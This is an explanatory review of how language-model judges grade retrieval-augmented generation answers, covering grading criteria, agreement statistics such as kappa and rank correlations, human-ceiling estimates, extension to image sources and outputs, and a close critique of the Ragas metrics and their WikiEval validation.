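# Language-model judges for retrieval-augmented generation: what has been validated for text, and whether it carries over to images

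## How a language model grades answers built from retrieved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches material relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from it. This compensates for two weaknesses of language models, which lack information about events after their training and tend to reproduce rare facts inaccurately. Given the right documents, a model can answer questions about last week's news or a company's internal files and cite the documents it used.

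Having people grade answers built from retrieved sources is slow. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), volunteers spent about two minutes comparing each pair of long answers, and they often knew too little about the technical topics to tell which answer was correct. Developers now mostly use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the answers.

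### From question to cited answer

Before any question arrives, a retrieval-augmented generation system cuts its documents into short passages ("chunks") and turns each one into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, a retriever looks for the passages closest to it. In many systems a reranker, usually another language model, then moves the most useful of these to the top. The best few passages, called the context, go to the generator, the model that writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025) surveys many variations on this design, including systems that search again halfway through an answer.

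Many systems also attach citations, which are compulsory at TREC, a long-running evaluation exercise backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which participants had to answer 105 questions in at most 400 words each, with citations attached sentence by sentence.

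Errors can occur at every step. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind and sorted its wrong answers into 16 types. Sometimes the search returns the wrong material. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever missed the chunk with the answer because the chunk used "the country" instead of the name. Sometimes the system finds the right passage but then drops it. In one case, the reranker placed the passage with a defendant's prison sentence below the cut-off, and the system answered that the context did not mention the sentence. Other answers contain invented facts, such as a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient who had been generally healthy. Some answers are true but don't address the question, as when the system was asked for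 the facts of a defendant's crimes and gave the verdict and the sentence.

The generator can also ignore its context altogether. Krishna and colleagues had their system write one answer from the passages it retrieved and another from random Wikipedia paragraphs, then asked people which they preferred. With one setting of the generator, 40% preferred the answer written from the retrieved passages, 33% preferred the other, and the rest called it a tie.

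It's hard to say how common each error is. Leung and colleagues used a language model to help classify 832 wrong answers, and it attributed roughly 30% each to chunking, retrieval and generation. It classified only 34 as fabrication. These shares are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage just 57.8% of the time. But *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports similar shares for a different system. Failed retrieval caused 32.5% of its errors, and in another 31.0% the generator had the correct evidence and still wrote a flawed answer. A grader that looks only for invented facts would therefore miss many errors.

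### Why counting shared words fails

Before language-model judges, researchers mostly graded answers by counting words, using measures such as the ROUGE family. The common version, ROUGE-L, compares an answer with a reference answer, usually written by a person, and finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps. If the reference is "Fold the sheet in half lengthwise", the answer "Fold the sheet in half widthwise" matches five of its six words but is wrong. "Crease the paper down the middle, long side to long side" is right but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

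The problem is worse for long answers, because there are many good ways to write one. Krishna and colleagues showed that ROUGE-L can fail badly on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Repeating the question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0, while two retrieval-based systems scored 16.1 and 18.5. Their own system scored 24.4 and the longest human-written answers scored 21.2, yet people preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

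*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with newer models. People rated answers to open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, and the study measured how well each automatic score correlated with their ratings (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation). Depending on which model wrote the answers, the correlation ranged from −0.14 to 0.29 for ROUGE-L and from 0.55 to 0.84 for a GPT-4 judge with detailed instructions.

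Word counting can still be useful. On a set of closed factual questions, Xian and colleagues found that ROUGE-L did slightly better than the judge, at 0.56 against roughly 0.5. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with human grades on 45 solutions. The human graders marked against the same model solution that ROUGE used, which probably raised the correlation. ROUGE seems to work when there is one good answer and more or less one way to word it, which isn't the case for instructions for folding a paper aeroplane.

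An inaccurate metric also distorts research that relies on it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested methods for detecting invented content, replacing ROUGE with a language-model judge that had agreed more closely with people in a human study. One detection method's score fell by as much as 45.9%.

### What a judge does instead

A judge is a language model with a grading prompt and sometimes extra training in grading. The evaluator fills in a prompt template with the question, the retrieved context, the answer and a description of what to look for, and the model returns a grade. *Tursio Database Search* (2026) traces the approach to Zheng and colleagues, who had strong models grade chat assistants and found over 80% agreement with human preferences. That figure may not hold for answers that have to stick to a set of documents.

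The grade can be a score, a label or a preference. Es, James and colleagues (2023) tried all three in *Ragas*, an evaluation toolkit for RAG. One prompt defines a quality and asks for a score from 0 to 10. Another asks the judge to rank two answers. In their main method of checking an answer against its context, the judge gives a brief explanation and then a yes or no for each statement in the answer.

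Judges can grade the retrieved material too. In *The RAT* (2026), one prompt gives the judge only the question and the documents, and the judge must reply "Yes" if the documents are enough to answer the question and "No" if they aren't. The TREC prompt breaks a long question into parts and has the judge grade each passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts the passage covers in detail, with a deduction for irrelevant text.

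A judge can use only its prompt and what it learned in training. If the evaluator leaves the retrieved context out of the prompt, the judge can't check the answer against it. This becomes important when some of the context is an image.

The judge's task also depends on whether the prompt includes a known good answer, called a reference. In reference-based grading it does, and the judge compares the system's answer with the reference. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 receives the question, the reference and the system's answer, and returns 1 if the two answers are consistent in meaning and 0 otherwise. *LIT-RAGBench* argues that this comparison is simple enough for a model to do reliably. But somebody has to write the references. Es and colleagues designed their measures to be reference-free because, they point out, people building a RAG system usually have no references. A reference-free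 judge must work out from the question and the context alone whether the answer is good, which is harder.

### What the grade is about

A single overall mark would hide the differences between the errors above, so most evaluations grade several qualities separately.

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the context supports. A claim is a short statement that someone can check on its own, such as "the first fold runs lengthwise". If an answer makes ten claims and the context supports eight, its faithfulness is 0.8. A faithful answer can still be false. If the retrieved page lists the folds for a paper aeroplane in the wrong order, an answer that repeats that order is fully faithful but wrong.

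Answer relevance measures how directly and completely an answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. If the question is how to make a paper aeroplane, confident but wrong instructions can score well, while an accurate history of paper aeroplanes should score badly. Context relevance measures how closely the retrieved material is confined to what the question needs, so a long page with one useful paragraph scores low. Es and colleagues care about this partly because long contexts cost money to process, and partly because models often make poor use of information in the middle of them.

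Nugget grading deals more directly with what an answer leaves out. A nugget is a fact that a good answer to a given question should contain. The idea dates from TREC's 2003 question-answering track, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models. An assessor, or now a language model, reads the relevant documents and lists the facts that matter. Each nugget gets the label "vital" (a good answer must have it) or "okay" (nice to have). For the aeroplane, folding the front corners in to the centre line would be vital, and advice on what paper to use would be okay. A person or a language model then marks which nuggets each answer contains, judging by meaning rather than wording. The list works as an answer key, so nugget grading sits somewhere between reference-based and reference-free grading, because nobody writes a reference answer but a person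 or a language model must decide in advance what a good answer contains.

Support means that a cited source backs the sentence that cites it. This is narrower than faithfulness. For example, if a sentence about the wings is based on the third passage in the context but cites the first, the sentence is faithful but its citation is wrong.

### Three versions of the same question

The paper aeroplane example comes from Ma, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Retrieval Augmented Multi-modal Generation*. They show two answers to the question. One uses only words and may be hard to follow, while the other places pictures among the steps. In a third setting, the source is a picture but the answer is text. A judge needs to read something different in each of the three settings.

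In the text-only setting, the system finds a written page of instructions and writes an answer from it. The judge reads the question, the page and the answer. It checks the claim "fold the top corners to the centre line" by looking for a sentence on the page that means the same thing.

In the visual-source setting, the answer is still text, but some of the evidence is in images, page scans, charts or video. In this example, the system has found a diagram of a rectangle with a dashed line and two curved arrows. No sentence in the source matches the claim about the corners, so the judge has to interpret the dashed line as a fold and the arrows as the direction the paper goes. This requires a multimodal judge, which receives images as well as text.

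Generators have trouble with this kind of reading. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) tested a pipeline that could retrieve only text, and it tended to fabricate answers confidently when questions depended on tables and images. Giving a generator images of the pages helps but doesn't eliminate errors. In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) always gave their generator images of the correct pages and varied only how much detail it received. Accuracy rose from 65.74% to 80.96% as they increased the number of visual tokens, the units into which a model breaks an image, from about 1,000 to 32,000 per question. A judge that reads page images runs on the same sort of model, so it may also misread a page even when it has the correct one.

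A judge that has a reference answer can grade answers about an image without the image, by comparing text with text. In *CUS-QA* (2025), language-model judges graded answers to questions about text and questions about images, and their grades correlated with human grades at around 0.6 to 0.8 for both. One of the judges, LLaMA 3.3 70B, doesn't accept images as input. But without the image, a judge can't check whether it supports claims in the answer that the reference doesn't mention.

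In the mixed-output setting, the answer contains images placed among its text. The judge has to read the images, the text around them and the position of each image, as well as the sources the answer came from. Such an answer can contain errors that a text-only answer cannot. In instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, for example, the picture beside step two might show a different model of aeroplane, or the right diagram might sit under the wrong step. The reader could then fail to fold the aeroplane even if every sentence is faithful to the sources.

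Evaluators have therefore added new criteria. *RAG-IGBench* (2025) scores text quality, image quality and the consistency between the two. To grade how well an image fits, Ma and colleagues give their judge only that image and the text just above and below it. This keeps the task manageable, but the judge can't detect when the same image appears twice in an answer.

Much of the evidence that language-model judges agree with people comes from written answers based on written sources. This leaves open how far a judge that grades written instructions reliably can be trusted when the source is a diagram or the answer includes pictures.

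## What agreement between a judge and people measures

To test a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of answers, run the judge on the same sample and compare the two sets of grades. They report the result as a figure such as 90% agreement or a correlation of 0.7. Agreement and correlation measure different things, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Yes-or-no grades

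The simplest measure is raw agreement. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines it as the share of items on which the judge and the person give the same grade:

raw agreement = number of matching grades / number of items

Suppose people check 100 answers and find 90 faithful and 10 unfaithful. One judge marks all 100 answers as faithful. Another correctly identifies 5 of the 10 unfaithful answers but wrongly marks 5 faithful ones as unfaithful.

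| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that catches half the bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers passed | 90 | 85 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 0 | 5 |
| Unfaithful answers passed | 10 | 5 |
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 0 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Both judges agree with people 90% of the time, although one of them can't detect a bad answer at all. Cohen's kappa (κ) separates them by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

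κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its usual mix of grades at random. For the judge that passes everything, A and C are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. The other judge passes 90% of answers, as people do, so C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

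Kappa depends on how common each grade is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), 52 of them "yes" and one "no", but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. So a kappa from a test with few bad answers isn't directly comparable with one from a test with many.

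Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement on each grade separately. For unfaithful answers, this is twice the number of answers that both the judge and people flag, divided by the total number of flags from the judge and people. The result is 0.5 for the judge that catches half the bad answers and 0 for the judge that passes everything. They also warn that verbal labels for kappa, such as "good" or "fair", rest on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs.

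The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if two labels were equally common. The raw figure also excludes comparisons that people called ties, which are presumably among the hardest for a judge to match.

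A judge can also agree with people on most answers and still get the overall score badly wrong. The judge that passes everything would score the system as 100% faithful when the true figure is 90%. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models and two simple text-matching programs grade answers to trivia questions. Some judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time but gave a system a score more than 10 points away from the human one. The study used Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but calculates chance agreement slightly differently. Related measures include weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two graders.

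### Scores and rankings

Many judges give scores rather than a yes or no. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation (ρ) is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, so only the order of the scores counts. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. Kendall's tau (τ) looks at every possible pair of items and asks whether the judge and the person put them in the same order:

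τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Both range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order. Random guessing would give about 50%. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.5.

Suppose a person ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, and a judge ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The judge has reversed two of the ten pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 80% and tau is 0.6. Four answers are one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 0.8. If the judge had ranked them B, C, A, D, E, it would still have reversed two pairs and tau would still be 0.6, but Spearman's correlation would drop to 0.7, because squaring the differences gives more weight to A being two places out.

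Real scores contain many ties. If a judge grades 100 answers from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond correlation* that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle ties. Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's rank correlation, adjusts for them. Pairwise accuracy needs a rule for ties, and a study that drops the pairs people called ties will usually report higher accuracy.

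Measured agreement also depends on which answers a study compares. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) generally calculates each measure separately for every question and then averages the results, so each answer is compared only with other answers to the same question. If a study pools all questions, agreement can rise just because the judge gives higher scores to answers to easier questions.

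Correlation measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores, not whether the two match. A judge that scores every answer exactly two points lower than people do has a correlation of 1 and a raw agreement of 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, therefore advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people. Only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa close to or above the kappa between people.

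### Single answers and whole systems

Researchers can apply these measures to single answers, sentences or images, which gives item-level agreement. They can also rank systems by the judge's average grades and by people's average grades, then compare the two rankings. This gives system-level agreement, which TREC papers call "run-level".

A judge that is poor on single answers can still rank systems well. Suppose one system is faithful in 80% of its answers and its rival in 70%, and a judge misgrades a random 30% of answers. The judge's kappa is only about 0.33. On average, it passes 62% of the better system's answers (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 58% of the rival's, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four but the order stays right. With 100 answers from each system, the judge would rank the better system first only about seven times in ten, because random errors often outweigh a four-point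 gap. With 1,000 answers each, it would rank the better system first about 97% of the time.

However, this only works if the judge treats both systems alike. Suppose the rival writes more confidently, so the judge wrongly passes 50% of its unfaithful answers instead of 30%. The rival's pass rate then rises to 64%, and it overtakes the better system. Grading more answers doesn't correct this error and makes the wrong result look more certain.

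Real judges show both patterns. Thakur and colleagues compare some of their judges to a strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the class correctly. One of their graders was a program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer. Its Scott's pi with people was 0.64, but its ranking of nine language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

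Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges grade 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots on which users had already voted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's verdicts had a kappa of 0.30 with the users' votes, and its ranking of the chatbots had a tau of 0.89 with theirs. For GPT-6 Luna, kappa was 0.05 and tau was 0.17. Luna did not settle on the voters' preferred chatbot in 16 of 23 pairs, even with as many as 100 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim caution that a ranking of only nine chatbots can't show whether a judge's errors are random or favour particular chatbots.

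System-level agreement is not a substitute for item-level agreement. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which the ranking of systems was perfect while agreement on single labels varied from 0.12 to 0.61. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that ordering judges by their item-level quality gave a substantially different list from ordering them by how well they rank systems. Which measure matters depends on what the judge is for. A developer choosing between two retrievers needs the ranking to be right, while someone who wants to block bad answers or find out why one went wrong needs the single grades to be right. Pradeep and colleagues found strong run-level agreement for automatic nugget grading but say that agreement on individual questions needs more work before the method can be used to diagnose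 failures.

Many rankings also contain too few systems for a high tau to be strong evidence of agreement. Three systems have only six possible orders, and tau can take only four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1). A judge that ordered them at random would get a perfect tau one time in six and a tau of at least 0.33 half the time. The chance of a perfect tau from random ordering is one in 24 with four systems and one in 120 with five.

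Agreement also depends on the mix of systems, since almost any judge can tell an excellent system from a terrible one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested whether judges could detect small but meaningful differences between strong search systems. Even the judge that did best on one set of rankings missed significant differences between some pairs of systems. Agreement on single answers likewise depends on how much their quality varies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that its item-level correlations are higher because the sample was chosen to include low, middling and high scores.

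### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, so it's unreasonable to expect a judge to match every human grade. Researchers often use the agreement between two people on the same task as a benchmark, called the human ceiling. But a judge can do considerably better than this ceiling. If two people's grades correlate at 0.51 and the judge's grades also correlate with a person's at 0.51, the judge may still have room to improve.

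Think of each person's score as an underlying consensus, meaning the average that a very large group of similar people would give, plus a personal error. Let V be the variance of the consensus from one answer to the next and E the variance of the errors. If the errors are independent and equally large for both people, then:

correlation between two people = V / (V + E)

correlation between one person and the consensus = √(V / (V + E))

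*Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast, explains why errors lower a correlation. A correlation divides a measure of how two sets of scores vary together by a measure of how much each set varies. Independent errors cancel out in the first measure but inflate the second. A comparison between two people contains two sets of errors, while a comparison between one person and the consensus contains only one.

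If two people correlate at 0.51, each of them correlates with the consensus at √0.51, or about 0.71. A perfect judge, which always gave the consensus score, would therefore correlate with a single annotator at 0.71. A judge that correlates with a single annotator at only 0.51 is about as noisy as another annotator, which is a useful but modest standard. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the same square root to set the ceiling for its model. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a similar result for weighted kappa and finds that agreement between two people understates the ceiling by more when the raters are noisier.

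The opposite mistake is to correlate the judge's scores with the average of several people's scores, then compare the result with the agreement between two individuals. An average contains less error than one person's score. If two people's scores correlate at 0.51, a judge as noisy as one annotator would correlate at about 0.62 with the average of three people and 0.69 with the average of 16. The judge would therefore appear to exceed the human ceiling even though it is no better than a single annotator.

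*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that its judge matched the average of 16 experts more closely than the experts matched one another in pairs. This would be expected even if the judge were no better than a typical expert.

A fairer method is to leave one person out and compare how well that person and the judge match everyone else. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people and a judge grade 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa against the majority was 0.73 and the average kappa between two people was 0.53, but those two figures aren't comparable. The correlations are more useful. Each person correlated with the average of the other three at 0.59 to 0.66, while the judge correlated with the average of all four at 0.70. Averaging four people instead of three reduces noise slightly, but that probably accounts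 for only about 0.02 of the judge's lead.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this idea into a formal test. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one person at a time and counts how often the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Because people cost more than models, the test subtracts an allowance from the person's result, so a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it is compared with. On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed.

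A ceiling is meaningful only if it's clear which kind the study used. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both the level of a typical rater and the stricter limit for an ideal scorer. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses the correlation between one person and the pooled ratings as an upper bound, but notes that models may exceed it.

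Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates what a correlation would be without measurement error. It divides the observed correlation by √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the people), where reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements. Leaving out the judge's reliability corrects only for human error, which gives an estimate of how well the judge would match the consensus if the human grades contained no error. If a judge correlates with one annotator at 0.45 and two annotators correlate with each other at 0.51, the judge's estimated correlation with the consensus is 0.45 / √0.51, or about 0.63. Under these assumptions the formula is exact for Pearson's correlation but only approximate for Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, because turning scores into ranks changes how the errors behave.

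These estimates can be very unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the usual margin of error is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known, when they are also estimates.

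The correction also assumes that people make independent errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can raise a correlation as well as lower it. If two annotators both accept a false claim because it sounds plausible, the formula treats their shared mistake as part of the consensus.

### When people themselves disagree

A judge can seem to match people well because the human grades are noisy. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a coin toss will always match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping the items by how much people agreed and reporting results for each group.

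In one dataset, people and Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking faithfulness. Over all the items, people had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 with one another, and the model had 0.72 with the majority of people. On the 58% of items where all the people agreed, the model's alpha was 0.83. The human alpha on these items was 1 only because the researchers selected them for unanimity, so it isn't a fair benchmark for the model. But the model disagreed with the unanimous human answer on 11% of these items, and those disagreements are hard to attribute to noisy human grades.

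Some answers have no single correct grade. Two careful readers might differ over whether "press the fold sharply" follows from "make a firm crease". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that most studies force raters to choose one grade even when they find several reasonable. If people tend to choose "no" in such cases and a judge tends to choose "yes", the data will show a disagreement even though the people and the judge interpret the answer the same way.

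Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every grade they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. When raters had a full set of options, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings without the full set.

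Guerdan and colleagues also tested five models on comments that people had rated for toxicity. The judge chosen by conventional agreement made the same decisions as people on 55% of comments, while the best judge did so on 84%, so the chosen judge was about 34% worse in relative terms. The dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The 34% loss appears if they assumed 30% of the time, but at 20% or below, the conventional method picked the best judge.

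### Reliability, agreement and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives much the same grades when run again on the same answers, but those grades can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first is perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs but clearly favoured answers in one position.

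Some reliability statistics largely reflect the responses being scored rather than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines one borrowed from school exams. Its value was 0.52 for one set of responses, and a scorer that made no errors would have got the same value.

Agreement means that the judge's grades match people's. It is stronger evidence than reliability that a judge can be trusted, but it doesn't guarantee correct comparisons between systems either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the risk of reporting a difference between systems where none exists can be highest when agreement is what researchers call "almost perfect". A small bias towards one system hardly lowers agreement, but it can look like a real difference in quality.

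A judge is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. It can be reliable and agree with people without being valid. For example, a faithfulness judge might ignore the retrieved page and pass any claim it recognises as true. Researchers might test it on 100 answers about paper aeroplanes, of which people consider 70 faithful and 95 come from accurate pages. When a page is accurate, true claims are usually faithful and false claims usually aren't, so the judge could match people on all 95 of those answers and be wrong only on the other five. Its raw agreement would then be 95% and its kappa about 0.88, and it could give the same grades every time. But if the system retrieves a page that lists the folds in the wrong order, the judge will fail an answer that repeats the page faithfully and pass one that gives the correct order instead. The researchers would need to test many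 more pages with errors to catch the problem.

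## The Ragas metrics and the human test behind them

Researchers probably cite Ragas more often than any other work as evidence that automatic grading of retrieval-augmented generation can be trusted. Es and colleagues released it in 2023 as a paper with a software library, and presented it in March 2024 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. They defined three metrics and compared each with human judgements on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The faithfulness metric agreed well with the human judgements, but the other two agreed noticeably less. The judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's.

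### Faithfulness

Ragas measures faithfulness in two steps. The judge first receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. It then receives the context along with the list of statements and marks each one "Yes" if the context supports it or "No" if it doesn't. The score is:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge marked "Yes".

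Suppose someone asks how to fold a paper aeroplane, and the retrieved page reads: "Fold a sheet of A4 in half lengthwise and open it again. Fold the top corners in to the centre line. Fold the plane in half and bend the wings down." The system's answer matches the page at first but adds some details of its own. The judge splits it into five statements:

1. The sheet should be A4. (Yes)
2. The first fold runs lengthwise. (Yes)
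3. The top corners fold in to the centre line. (Yes)
4. The wings bend down 2 cm from the bottom edge. (No)
5. A paper clip on the nose helps the plane fly straight. (No)

Faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6. The advice about the paper clip may well be true, but it counts against the answer because the page doesn't mention it.

The score depends on how the judge splits the answer into statements, which the prompt leaves to the judge. Merging the first two statements would have given a score of 2/4, or 0.5, and merging the last two instead would have given 3/4, or 0.75. A single wrong verdict on the original five would change the score by 0.2.

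Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show how badly this can go in *RAG-Zeval*. They trained a small model to split and check answers in much the same way. In one test, the question asked for the launch price of the PlayStation 3, and the model checked two answers against a reference that contained the prices. The first answer said the source didn't mention the price. The second gave the correct prices with some unnecessary remarks, and people considered it significantly better. Before training, the model treated the first answer as a single statement and wrongly accepted it, for a score of 1. It split the second answer into three statements, put both prices into one of them and wrongly rejected that statement, for a score of 1/3. After training, the first answer scored 0 and the second scored 3/4.

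### Answer relevance

To measure answer relevance, Ragas works backwards from the answer. The judge sees only the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. If the answer addresses the user's question properly, the generated questions should resemble it. The score is the average similarity between the embedding of the user's question q and those of the n generated questions:

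AR = (sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)) / n

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The Ragas documentation illustrates *Response Relevancy* with a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. If the answer gives only the location, the questions a model generates from it will cover only the location and be less similar to the original. A model can reconstruct both parts of the question from an answer that also mentions Paris.

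An answer that named Lyon as the capital would score about as well, because it would lead to almost the same generated questions. The score is also hard to interpret on its own. In another example from the documentation, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer gives the exact date. That answer scores about 0.92, although it is complete and contains nothing superfluous.

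### Context relevance

For context relevance, the judge copies out the sentences in the context that could help answer the question, without changing them. If it finds none, it returns "Insufficient Information". The score is:

CR = number of extracted sentences / total number of sentences in the context

If the context has ten sentences and the judge extracts four, the score is 0.4. The formula penalises padding, as Es and colleagues intended, but it doesn't measure whether the context is sufficient. A 100-sentence page that contains a complete answer in four sentences scores 0.04, while a single sentence that answers half the question scores 1.

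### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset with human judgements of all three qualities, so they built WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after ChatGPT's reported training cutoff. ChatGPT wrote a question based on each page's introduction, then answered it with that introduction in its prompt.

The researchers then needed something worse to compare with each answer or context:

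- For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered the same question without the Wikipedia page.
- For answer relevance, the prompt told ChatGPT to answer in an incomplete manner.
- For context relevance, the researchers padded the introduction with sentences from pages that link to it. A few pages had no such links, so ChatGPT wrote the extra text.

Two annotators chose the better member of each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases for faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% for answer relevance, and they settled the rest by discussion. Ragas counted as correct when it scored the annotators' choice higher.

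Es and colleagues ran the same test on two simpler prompts, one asking ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 10 and the other asking for a direct choice. The table shows the share of pairs on which each method agreed with people, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 (84–99%) | 0.78 (64–88%) | 0.70 (55–82%) |
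| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 (58–84%) | 0.52 (37–66%) | 0.63 (48–76%) |
| Direct choice | 0.54 (39–68%) | 0.40 (26–55%) | 0.52 (37–66%) |

The intervals assume 50 comparisons per metric, one for each Wikipedia page. Es and colleagues don't give the actual number, and two of their figures don't fit 50 exactly. For example, 50 right-or-wrong comparisons could give 0.94 or 0.96, but not 0.95. Counting ties as half a match might explain this.

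If the assumption is roughly right, Ragas clearly beat the 0-to-10 score on faithfulness and answer relevance. On context relevance, its seven-point lead could easily be due to chance, and the lower end of its interval is only just above guessing. When ChatGPT gave both members of a pair the same score, the researchers picked one at random, so about half of all ties counted as errors. This put the 0-to-10 score at a disadvantage, and some of Ragas's lead on faithfulness may come from how often whole-number scores tie.

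On faithfulness, Ragas matched the annotators' final choice about as often as the annotators had initially matched each other. Its match rate was 12 points lower than theirs on answer relevance and 25 points lower on context relevance.

### Why some of the pairs were easy

The faithfulness pairs were easy to judge because the researchers had the model write one answer with the page and one without it. The model's training data probably didn't cover the events, so without the page it could do little more than guess or decline to answer. The answer written with the page could take names, dates and whole phrases from it.

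Li and colleagues found that simple word matching was nearly enough to tell the two apart. On the same pairs, ROUGE-L picked the more faithful answer 90% of the time, and BLEU, a similar measure from machine translation, was right 86% of the time. Neither measure takes account of meaning, which makes the 0.95 for Ragas less impressive.

A harder test would compare two answers that both draw on the page, one with a single invented detail. WikiEval has no pairs made this way, so it provides little evidence that Ragas would detect the unsupported "2 cm" in the paper aeroplane example.

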